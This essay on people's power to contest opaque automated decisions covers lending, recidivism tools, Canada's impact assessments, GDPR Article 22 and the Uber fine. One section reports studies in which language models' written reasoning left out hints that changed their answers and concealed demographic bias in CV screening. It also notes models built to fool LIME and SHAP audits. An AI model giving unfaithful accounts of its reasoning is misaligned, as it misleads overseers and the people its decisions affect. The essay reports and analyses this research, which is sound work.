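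The 38% bound applies to the draw of a model before anyone knows its answer, so it doesn't show that her refusal, which has already happened, has at least a 38% chance of being wrong. The bank's model is one of the 62 that refuse her, which are all wrong about her if approval was correct and all right if it wasn't. Let q be the probability, given everything else anyone knows about her, that approval was correct. Before the draw, the chance of an error is 0.62q + 0.38(1 − q), which is never less than 0.38. After a refusal, the chance that it is wrong is q. If q is 0.1, the chance of an error is about 40% before the draw and 10% after the refusal. She could put her own chance at 38% only by adding an assumption to the theorem, perhaps a sensible one, that the share of models approving her equals the probability that approval was correct.

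The bank could also let all 100 models vote, and the result would be another refusal. So disagreement alone seems too weak to overturn a refusal, although Freiesleben and colleagues think it can be enough. Disagreement is still a very good reason for a review, because it shows that the bank's method does not settle her case. The reviewer should also look at how the models disagree. If all 100 estimates are close to the cut-off, she is a borderline applicant. If they are scattered far above and far below it, the data provide little information about people like her, so any information she can add is more useful.

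She could instead complain that she lost the loan because of chance variation in training, whether or not she deserved it. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) observe that such arbitrariness can seem unimportant on average but still severely harm one person. For medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) proposes requiring all the equally valid models to agree.

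The number of people who could complain depends heavily on the setting. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They built 78 similarly accurate replacements and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. All 78 models gave the same prediction in nearly 70% of cases, and most disagreements were close to the cut-off. On data about COMPAS scores, by contrast, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found conflicting predictions for about half of the people. Part of the difference may come from extra conditions on the Catalan models, which, for instance, had to make similar errors across groups and could not raise a prisoner's risk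 score because of progress in rehabilitation.

The result also depends on who assembles the set of models, which matters if the bank does it. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which the outcomes of half the cases were as random as a coin toss, so good models should split evenly on them. Ten thousand models trained on the same sample mostly failed to show this split, while two hundred trained on varied samples came close to it. If a bank reports no disagreement about an applicant, it may have compared models that were too similar.

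### Can the models be made to agree?

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that nobody has to accept much multiplicity. Suppose two models disagree about a group of 1,000 past borrowers. One predicts that 50% will repay and the other 80%. If 75% did repay, the first model's estimates for the group were too low, and its developers can improve it by raising them. They then look for the next large group on which the models differ and do the same. Every correction makes one of the models more accurate, so the process soon ends, with two models that nearly agree about nearly everyone.

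The procedure seems to work. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested it on five datasets, including one of German credit records, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, and the paired models ended up making almost identical predictions. This is a serious objection to basing a general right of challenge on multiplicity, since a bank could remove most of the disagreement between its models before it refused anyone.

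It is less complete in lending, though. The corrections require data on what happened to people, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Two estimates that differ by one percentage point can also fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. And Roth and colleagues stress that the corrections guarantee only that the models agree, because the process stops when they match, even if both are still wrong.

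They also ask what to say to "Kasey", who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They answer that because so few people are in his position, the decision maker can send his case to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is better for Kasey.

Singh and Castillo tested that kind of generosity with a policy that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. They call it a "built-in appeal" because prisoners get the result of a successful objection without having to object. It also spares them from having to prove a disagreement between models that they cannot see. Compared with single models trained for accuracy alone, the policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how one weighs the two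 mistakes. Nobody has yet tried the policy with the prison staff who would use the scores.

### Correcting the file

The applicant's best argument is still that the missed payment was her namesake's. She can make this argument without knowing how the model works. She has to prove her true characteristics and then show that the model would have approved her if it had used them. The bank would have difficulty disputing this, because it could reject her conclusion only by doubting its own model.

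To do this, she needs to see the data the bank holds on her. She also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*, which would let her run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs that she chooses. Without that access, she could get the entry removed and never learn whether it had affected the decision.

Counterfactual explanations are a poor substitute for letting people check their records. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her it would have approved her with a ratio below some figure, and she knows hers is already below it, she has found the error. But the bank might instead tell her something about her savings, which would not reveal the error. It would be far simpler to show her the record and ask if it is right.

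An applicant can use this ground for a challenge even when the model is completely opaque, but she has to treat the model as correct, since otherwise its new output would prove nothing. If the model is as erratic as the one that gave a better result for a loan of 1,382 than for one of 1,344, a trivial correction might reverse a refusal for no good reason. She might also not realise that some of the entries are hers to correct. For example, a lender may have estimated a self-employed person's monthly expenses, and the estimate can be misleading without being a clerical error.

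### Evidence the model never saw

Sometimes the file is accurate and the model is as good as those data allow, but the person affected knows something the file leaves out. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history. They call such facts *overruling evidence* if considering them would change the decision. They base this idea on an old principle in the theory of knowledge, that people should judge by all the evidence they have.

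They also offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence lead to no more mistakes on average, provided the decision maker uses the evidence perfectly. If every mistake counts equally, this isn't true for every cut-off. Suppose a bank with a cut-off of 70% approves a group of people who each seem 80% likely to repay. It is wrong about 20% of them. New evidence then shows that half of them are 95% likely to repay and the other half 65%. The bank now refuses the second half and is wrong about 35% of the group. (It may still be better off, because a cut-off of 70% makes sense only if a bad loan costs more than a lost customer.) But this problem doesn't affect appeals against refusals. With a cut-off above 50%, the bank reverses a refusal only if the applicant turns out to be more likely than not to repay, so it makes fewer mistakes.

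The practical difficulties are greater. The bank has a model for the facts in its files but none for a version history or a letter from a new employer. As Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, the applicant must therefore explain why her evidence should change the estimate, and the two sides end up negotiating. She will also leave out whatever hurts her case, so a reviewer cannot treat her evidence as a fair sample. Some mistakes also leave no evidence. If an applicant who looks very unlikely to repay is going to win the lottery next year and pay everything back, nobody can prove it today.

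Opacity is a problem earlier, when she has to decide what evidence to send. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated him low-risk if he ate meat. This pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't fit him. The counterfactual helps him see which fact about his health is worth mentioning, even though it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

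He could use it only because he knew about iron, anaemia and his own disorder, and Huang and Grote admit that this is a lot to ask. He also hasn't shown that his risk is low, since thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. His evidence is enough to start a review but not to settle it, because it undermines the apparent reason for the model's prediction without showing that the prediction is wrong.

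### Forbidden reasons

Discrimination is the one complaint for which a counterfactual can be direct evidence about the applicant's own case. Suppose a company's model rejects a job applicant, Kenji, but would have accepted him if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. He doesn't have to show that he was the better candidate, only that his race made the difference, which the counterfactual shows. The finding that explanations reveal only nearby errors applies to complaints about accuracy, so it doesn't conflict with Huang and Grote's view that the right counterfactual can support a charge of discrimination.

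Knowing what change would have altered a decision is often only part of the proof a person needs to challenge it. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, sued after personality tests counted against him when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. He would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness explained the result and had little to do with how well he could do the work. Changing a person's recorded race also won't reveal discrimination if the model uses postcode as a proxy for race.

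The larger problem is getting the right counterfactual. Kenji's application might have succeeded if he were of a different race, but it might also have succeeded with one more year of experience. Both statements are true, and a company that fears a lawsuit will prefer to tell him about the experience. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection. They would let Kenji rely on any true counterfactual about a forbidden feature, as long as the decision depends on that feature robustly enough to justify a review. Requiring the company to report the smallest change wouldn't help, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a year of experience is a smaller change than a different race. Requiring it to report the main reason wouldn't help either, because Kenji has a complaint if race made any difference, even if something else mattered more.

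To rule out discrimination, somebody would have to check every combination of changes to the forbidden features. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two forbidden features therefore require three checks. If each of k features has one alternative value, there are 2^k − 1 combinations, because each feature either changes or stays the same and the case where nothing changes doesn't count. Five features require 31 checks and ten require 1,023. Features with more than one alternative value require more.

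Huang and Grote would let the person affected by a decision query the model several times. She, rather than the company, would choose which changes to test, and she could use what she knows about her life. She needs much the same access to correct her file. The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough answers people could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. She also may not know what to ask, just as a patient with headaches may not realise which of her habits matter. Huang and Grote therefore suggest a case worker who knows the law, the subject and earlier cases, as well as a public summary of the features the model relies on most. They concede that all this costs money and may expose trade secrets or help people game the system.

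Even with a small allowance of queries, Kenji may need only one that shows a forbidden feature changing the outcome. But if he runs ten and finds nothing, 21 of the 31 combinations are still untested, so a company shouldn't be able to cite those results as proof of its innocence.

### Arguing with a black box

On most of these grounds, the applicant has to make the case. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure in which the institution would have to argue too. It treats the whole organisation as a black box and turns the challenge into a structured debate between the person and a representative of the institution. The representative would have to justify the decision with a reason that satisfies the relevant laws and policies. Describing how the system reached its output would not be enough, because a statement such as "We took your age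 into account" may explain a refusal without justifying it.

The representative begins by asserting, without giving a reason, that the refusal was right. This is the weakest kind of argument, and the applicant can oppose it by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The representative must then base the refusal on a fact, such as that she is over 18 and so cannot have a youth loan. She may answer that an exception covers unemployed people under 25. The representative may then point to an identity card that gives her age as 26. Arguments from records are the strongest, though she can still object that the record is wrong. She can also argue that the bank applied the wrong rule, or that it approved someone with the same characteristics. The debate ends when one side has no strong enough reply.

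This in effect puts the burden of proof on the institution. If the applicant denies that the refusal was right and the institution can give no reason for it, the institution loses. She can win this way without knowing anything about the model. Michael and Christodoulos Ioannou have built a prototype of an automated arbitrator for such debates, but Dignum and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in practice.

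With a learned model, much would depend on which arguments the rules allow and how they rank them. The bank would naturally reply that the model scored her below the cut-off and is usually right. If that counts as a strong argument, she again has to show why she is an exception. If it doesn't, the bank has to find a reason in her own circumstances, and it may have bought the model because it had no reliable way of doing that.

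## Can the opacity of a system be measured well enough for a rule?

Under a scaling rule, somebody has to decide how opaque the bank's system is before setting how much power an applicant should have to contest its decisions. The bank will want a low figure and the applicant a high one, so an outsider must be able to check the measurement. The measurement must also reflect how opaque the system is to a particular person, not just how complicated it is.

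A regulator could measure a system's opacity by looking at the type of model, testing whether people can predict its output, checking how closely a simple explanation matches the model, counting how often equally good models disagree, or asking the decision maker for reasons. The bank's two points tables and its learned model are useful cases for testing these five measures.

| Measure | Published table | Secret table | Learned model |
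|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Clear | Clear | Opaque |
| Applicant can predict the output | Clear | Opaque | Opaque |
| Simple explanation matches the model | Clear | Clear to an auditor with access | Depends on the fit |
| Equally good models disagree | Depends on the data | Same as for the published table | Depends on the data |
| Decision maker gives reasons on demand | Clear | Opaque if the bank refuses | Opaque, apart from some causes |

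The two tables contain the same formula, so a measure based on the formula alone gives both the same score, even though the applicant can check only one of them.

### The type of model

The type of model is easy to establish, since a bank can hardly deny that it uses a neural network. But models of the same type can vary greatly in size. A decision tree can have five questions, few enough to fit on a postcard, or five thousand.

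Official categories can also separate models in ways unrelated to opacity. Canada's federal government has its departments fill in a questionnaire about their automated systems. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025) includes a question on whether a model is "discriminative" or "generative". One of its examples of a generative model is naive Bayes, a simple statistical method in which each fact about a person raises or lowers a score by a fixed amount. Naive Bayes is in effect a points table, but it falls in the same category as a large language model.

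A bank could also hide a complex model inside a simple one. Suppose it trains a neural network to turn several hundred facts into a "stability rating" and makes that rating one line of its points table, worth up to 40 of the 60 points an applicant needs. The bank can truthfully call its system a points table, but an applicant who loses 30 points on that line still can't tell why she lost them.

### Can people predict the output?

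A prediction test comes closer to measuring understanding. The tester gives people whatever information applicants get, shows them some files, and asks whether the bank would approve each one. The share of correct answers is misleading if most decisions go the same way. If a bank refuses 80% of applicants, someone who guesses "refused" every time will be right 80% of the time. A fairer score is

(a − b) / (1 − b),

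where a is the share of decisions that people predict correctly and b is the share they would get right by always guessing the commonest answer. People who predict 90% of this bank's decisions score (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so they achieve half the possible improvement on guessing. With the published table, they should score close to 1. With the secret table, common sense about income and debts might lift them a little above 0.

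This test picks up secrecy and lack of expertise as well as complexity. A regulator can also run it separately on applicants, debt advisers and the bank's own reviewers, who may get very different scores.

However, an average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 900 of 1,000 files are obvious and people predict them all correctly, while the other 100 are close to the cut-off and people guess right only half the time. Overall accuracy is 95%, but people can't predict the results of the borderline applicants, who may well have the best grounds for a challenge. People can also learn to predict without understanding. Someone who has seen a thousand refusals may notice that the bank turns down nearly everyone from two postcodes, and still not know whether the postcode is the reason. On Vaassen's account, understanding a result means knowing what would change it, so a better test is to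 alter one fact in a file and ask people whether the decision will change. Because the bank could improve its score by supplying easy files or testing its own staff, an outsider should choose both the files and the people.

### Does the explanation match the model?

Prediction tests are expensive because they need many people. Software can more cheaply measure *fidelity*, the share of cases in which a simple explanation gives the same answer as the model. The explanation might be a short list of weights like the ones LIME produces.

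Lopsided decisions distort this measure too. If a bank's model refuses 80% of applicants, the "explanation" that it refuses everybody matches the model 80% of the time. Making an explanation longer can also raise its fidelity, and a complete copy of the model would match it perfectly while explaining nothing. So a fidelity figure means little without a limit on the explanation's length.

Even a short explanation with high fidelity can give the wrong reason. Suppose a model marks down people of one ethnic origin, most of whom live in the same district. An explanation that mentions the district but not the origin could match nearly every decision. A dishonest lender could arrange something similar on purpose. LIME and a related method, SHAP, rely on artificial files. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real files but not on the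 artificial ones.

### Disagreement measures something else

Disagreement among equally good models can be measured for each applicant as well as for the system, but it shows how far the data determine an applicant's result, not how opaque the system is. An applicant who is refused a loan can follow every step of the bank's published table, even though the bank could have drawn it up in many equally accurate ways, some of which would have got her the loan. Conversely, a neural network may give an applicant with enormous debts the same result as every equally good model, although nobody can trace how it arrived at her score.

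A rule that measured opacity by disagreement between models would give extra power to contest decisions to some people who can already see exactly why they lost, and withhold it from others who cannot. A bank could also lower the measured disagreement by comparing only similar models.

### Asking for reasons and checking them

The remaining option is for a regulator to draw, say, 100 past refusals at random and give the bank two weeks to state the main reasons for each. This fits the purpose of a scaling rule best, because applicants usually lack a reason they can dispute. Under this test, a secret table counts as opaque for as long as the bank withholds its reasons. The test also works for a loan officer or an interview panel, though their answers are harder to check.

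The weakness is that anyone can make up a reason. When software makes the decision, the regulator can test the reasons by changing the facts the bank cited and running the model again. If the bank says it refused someone because of her debts, the model should approve her when her debts are changed to an ordinary level. But if her debts and her missed payments were each enough for a refusal, lowering the debts alone would not change the decision, even though they were a real reason. The regulator should therefore change all the facts the bank listed for her together. A bank that lists forty facts would nearly always pass this test, so the number of facts has to be limited, perhaps to four.

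Suppose the bank's reasons hold up in 70 of the 100 cases. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about nine percentage points either way, so the test can easily distinguish this bank from one whose true figure is 20%, but not from one at 75%. That is precise enough for a rule with two or three bands of opacity, but not for a rule under which an applicant's rights grow with each percentage point of opacity.

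Passing the test shows only that the stated facts changed the decision. It is up to the applicant to dispute whether they are good reasons. The important choice may also have been made outside the model. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, draws on earlier research to point out that explaining a system's outputs is often not enough to hold an agency to account, because undocumented workflows and data pipelines also shape what the system does. For example, a bank may have an unwritten rule about which applications go to the model, and rerunning the model would not reveal it.

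### Language models can always supply a reason

The opacity of systems built on large language models is particularly easy to underestimate. An employer can ask such a model to read a CV, decide whether to interview the candidate, and explain the decision, and it will produce a fluent explanation every time. A regulator who checked only whether a system could give reasons would therefore rate these systems among the most transparent.

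Researchers test these explanations by adding something that influences the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

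*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied a situation closer to a job applicant's. Language models screened candidates whose CVs differed in signs of race or sex. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not show this bias.

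The hint experiment used exam questions, and developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may not hold for the systems employers use at the end of 2026. Karvonen and Marks's method still applies, though. They changed the CVs and compared the results, so they did not have to trust any model's explanation of its own decisions. A regulator could do the same, but a language model may give different answers when it reads the same CV twice, so the regulator would have to run each version many times and compare how often each leads to an interview.

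Looking inside the model to see what drove its answer would be better still. Interpretability researchers try to do this by working out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach its answers. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even where it succeeded, it captured only a small fraction of what happened inside the model.

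A reading of a model's internal activity that leaves out most of what happened should not settle a dispute between an employer and a job applicant. It might reasonably be enough to start a review, for example if it suggested that the model had used the applicant's age. Most employers could not produce a reading at all, because they rent their models from other companies and cannot access that activity.

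### How Canada scores its own systems

Canada's federal government already scores its automated systems and attaches duties to the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. The government's timeline, *Progress on AI in government*, dates the directive to 2019 and its latest amendment to June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, reports that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

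In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data can add 55 points and questions about the decision's impact 52. Questions about the algorithm can add only 15, or about 9% of the total, and some of those points are unrelated to opacity. In the questions published in spring 2025, departments had to say whether the algorithm would be a trade secret and whether its process would be "difficult to interpret or to explain". The other algorithm questions covered matters such as the kind of model, whether it would keep learning in use, and whether it considered protected characteristics.

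The percentage score puts each system at one of four levels. Level II begins at 26%, or 44 points. A system that got all 15 algorithm points and no others would score 9% and stay at Level I, while a perfectly transparent system could in principle get the other 154 points, or 91%, and reach Level IV. So opacity can raise a system's level only if other risks have already brought it close to the next one. This is consistent with the directive's definition of procedural fairness, under which people are owed more of it the more significant the decision is and the more it affects their rights and interests.

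The system's ability to give reasons is scored separately, as one of the measures that reduce risk. These measures are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them (62 points) may take 15% off its risk score. A system with 48 risk points (28%, Level II) would then drop to about 41 (24%, Level I). Since a department can miss 15 points and still get the deduction, it could very probably get it for a system that never gives a reason.

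A worse problem is that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. Suppose it has bought a system from a company that will not reveal how it works. The department would get points for the trade secret, but it might not know whether the process was difficult to explain, and it would then get no points for that. The spring 2025 version let departments answer "unsure" to some questions about their data, but not to the question about whether the process was difficult to explain.

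### What the level changes

Systems at higher levels get more scrutiny. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, at least one outside expert must review a system at Level II or III, and at least two must review a system at Level IV. The directive's 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels. Above Level I, a department that refuses someone a benefit must also explain that particular decision to them.

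By contrast, the duty to offer "recourse", the Canadian documents' term for a way to challenge the decision, is the same at all four levels. The 2023 text required departments to provide "any applicable recourse options that are available", which created no new right of appeal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, proposed that these options be timely, effective and easy to access, again at every level. In the 2023 text, the parts of the power to contest that grow with the level are notice and information. That text has no rules on who bears the burden of proof or whether a challenge suspends the decision.

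The duty to explain also depends on the department being able to describe how its system reaches decisions. Under the 2024 draft, the explanation to a person refused a benefit would cover the main factors, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights". A department that uses a points table could easily provide this, but one that uses a learned model might be unable to do so accurately.

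### A random forest that was not "difficult to explain"

A form from the employment insurance programme shows how much the score depends on the people who fill it in. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada used an older version of the questionnaire to assess a model that sorts requests to recalculate benefits. An officer may have to recalculate a benefit when new information about a claim arrives, and the department receives about 300,000 of these tasks a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the tasks with no predicted change and give officers more time for the others.

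The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, often hundreds, that each learn from a different random sample of the data and then vote. A person can read any one tree, but the result depends on all of them. The department answered "No" to a question about whether the process would be difficult to interpret or explain, which added no points. It also answered "No" to a later question on the same form about whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required.

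These answers do not strictly contradict each other. The department's analysts may have meant that they could explain how random forests work in general, or which facts usually matter most. But a claimant would want to know why the model predicted no change in her own benefit, and the department had said the system could not provide that reason. The question does not specify who has to find the process difficult or what they would have to explain, so a technically trained official could answer "No" in good faith.

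The system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, where the department had no duty to get peer review or notify claimants. The department described two other safeguards: staff make random spot checks of claims with no predicted change, and an officer carries out the recalculation if a claimant asks about her file. But a claimant who does not know that the department has closed a recalculation has little reason to ask.

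The department itself said that the worst case is the model predicting no change for a person entitled to more money. It also said the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims that would stay the same. If this means that 90% of the recalculations the model marks as "no change" would change nothing, then 100 in every 1,000 of those would have changed somebody's benefit. If it means that the model recognises 90% of the claims that would stay the same, the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses.

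A "Yes" would probably not have changed the system's level, so there is no need to suspect the department of cheating. On the 2026 scale, 30 points would be 18%, and reaching Level II would take 14 more points, almost as many as the whole algorithm area can add. The more serious problem is that nobody outside the department had to check its answers. Peer reviewers begin by confirming a department's answers and the resulting level, but only systems at Level II or above need a reviewer. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore avoids the review that might have revealed the mistake.

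For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials who oversee the tool. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality and said they tend to be more robust when departments work with his team, which is optional. Early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about law or the effects on people's rights. Still, departments have to publish their results, so anyone can compare the two answers about the random forest. Kaye also interviewed William Tao, an immigration lawyer. For his clients, these forms are the main public source of information about the systems that help decide their cases.

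For a scaling rule, the department's answer about whether it can produce reasons is more useful than its answer about how hard the system is to understand, because an outsider can test it. An auditor could pick 100 closed recalculations, ask why the model expected no change in each, and count how many of the reasons hold up when the model is rerun with the relevant facts changed. If the department could not answer or did not know, the auditor would record the system as opaque instead of giving it the lowest opacity score.

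## When do current laws give a right to contest?

Under Canada's directive, opacity can add a few points to a system's risk score, but it is not a criterion in most laws that give people rights against automated decisions. Those rights depend on how large a part the software played and how much the person stood to lose. An applicant whose bank uses a published points table usually has the same rights as one whose bank uses a learned model, provided both banks automate their refusals to the same degree. Opacity does indirectly affect how some of these laws apply, though, and it can leave the applicant with less power to contest.

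### Decisions that no human makes

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The article lets a decision maker fully automate such a decision under three exceptions: a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention from the decision maker, give her point of view, and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. The right to contest therefore applies mainly to decisions that may lawfully be automated. If no exception applies, the decision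 maker should not have fully automated the decision, and the person can complain to a regulator or sue.

If our bank's software sends out refusals without anyone looking at them, Article 22 covers the decisions whether the software uses the published table, the secret table or the learned model. If a loan officer properly weighs each application, Article 22 doesn't apply in any of the three cases, even if the officer considers a score that nobody can explain.

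The officer must play a real part in the decision, not just sign whatever the software recommends. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes draft guidance from March 2025 in which the Dutch data protection authority took the view that human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when warranted.

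Companies might also try to avoid the rule by dividing the work, so that one calculates a score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only passed information to lenders.

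The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. After this ruling, a person can challenge the bureau that calculated her score, and the bureau cannot defend itself just by saying that a bank employee was involved.

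One of the court's reasons did concern opacity. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand that SCHUFA explain its logic, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. (The court's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling in 2025 addressed how much a company must then explain.) But the court's test is whether the lender draws strongly on the score, so a score that met this test would still have come under Article 22 even if SCHUFA had published its formula.

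### The drivers Uber cut off

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and for failing to inform drivers properly. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, compared with a maximum of 4%.

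The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the systems closed the account permanently. Drivers lost all income from Uber while their accounts were blocked.

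The authority found that no human took part in these decisions. The French regulator, which had received the original complaint and worked on the case with the Dutch, described a "complete absence of human intervention" in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority therefore did not have to consider whether a reviewer had enough time, information or decision-making power.

Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final judgment by October 2026.

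The finding on Article 22 did not depend on the software being hard to understand. A rule that removes drivers whose ratings stay below some level is simple enough that a driver who knew the level could apply it himself. The drivers knew too little about how Uber made these decisions, but the authority treated that as a separate breach of the duty to inform them. This breach didn't give them a stronger right to challenge the result.

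The case also shows that a legal prohibition may do little for someone who has just lost an income. A French human rights organisation complained to the regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, but the fine came six years later and does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the drivers seek data about the decisions, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

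### Lifting the ban but keeping the challenge

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. The proposal would have turned the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also have let companies use the contract exception even when a human could decide just as well, which would have settled a dispute over whether automation is "necessary" for the contract in such cases.

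PPC Land comments that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. Uber would have had more room to argue that it needed automation to perform its contracts with drivers. But the proposal kept the separate paragraph that lets people obtain human intervention and contest a decision, so Uber would still have had to offer both. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change from its compromise text in spring 2026, and the change cannot become law without the Council's agreement.

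The United Kingdom has made a change similar to the one the Commission wanted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Companies and public bodies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

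Under the British act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human had a "meaningful" involvement in making it. Anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate things like a person's reliability or finances. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The right to contest therefore still depends on how automated the decision is and what is at stake, so a borrower in London can contest a decision made with the published table as readily as one made with the learned model.

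For our applicant, the difference between the two regimes may be smaller than it looks. She mostly wants somebody to consider the evidence about her namesake, and she can demand that under either regime if the contract exception covers her bank. The European prohibition matters more to people like the Uber drivers, who can object that a machine should not have made the decision.

### Replacing a person or influencing one

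The US states of California and Colorado will both start applying new rules on 1 January 2027, but the rules differ widely in which systems they cover. California's rules, which are part of its privacy regulations, cover systems that "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*. In Colorado, software only has to "materially influence" a decision to be covered by the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The governor signed that bill in May 2026, and it replaced the state's 2024 AI act before that act took effect.

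Suppose a loan officer sees the learned model's score, reads the rest of the applicant's file, and can approve the loan whatever the score is. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California counts a human as involved if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the officer meets all three conditions, California's rules do not apply. Colorado's rules probably do, because the score only has to be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking applicants or recommending a refusal.

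California's rules also apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses, such as those with revenue above roughly $28 million a year or with personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work and health care. Colorado's act has no size threshold. It also covers insurance and essential public services, and it applies to some decisions about price as well as refusals.

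What a person can demand also differs. A Californian business must normally let people opt out of the automated system, but according to the National Law Review, it can choose instead to let them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An opt-out is a poor substitute for an appeal, because people have to decide whether to use it before they know how the system will treat them. If the bank offers only an opt-out and the applicant doesn't take it, she may have no appeal if it refuses her. A business doesn't have to offer either if it uses the system only to assess people's ability to perform for hiring or admission, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected job applicant might therefore have less recourse than a rejected borrower.

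She can still ask a Californian business how the system processed her data, what output it produced, and how the business used that output. The regulations on automated decisions don't mention correcting the data, but Californian law includes a separate right to do so.

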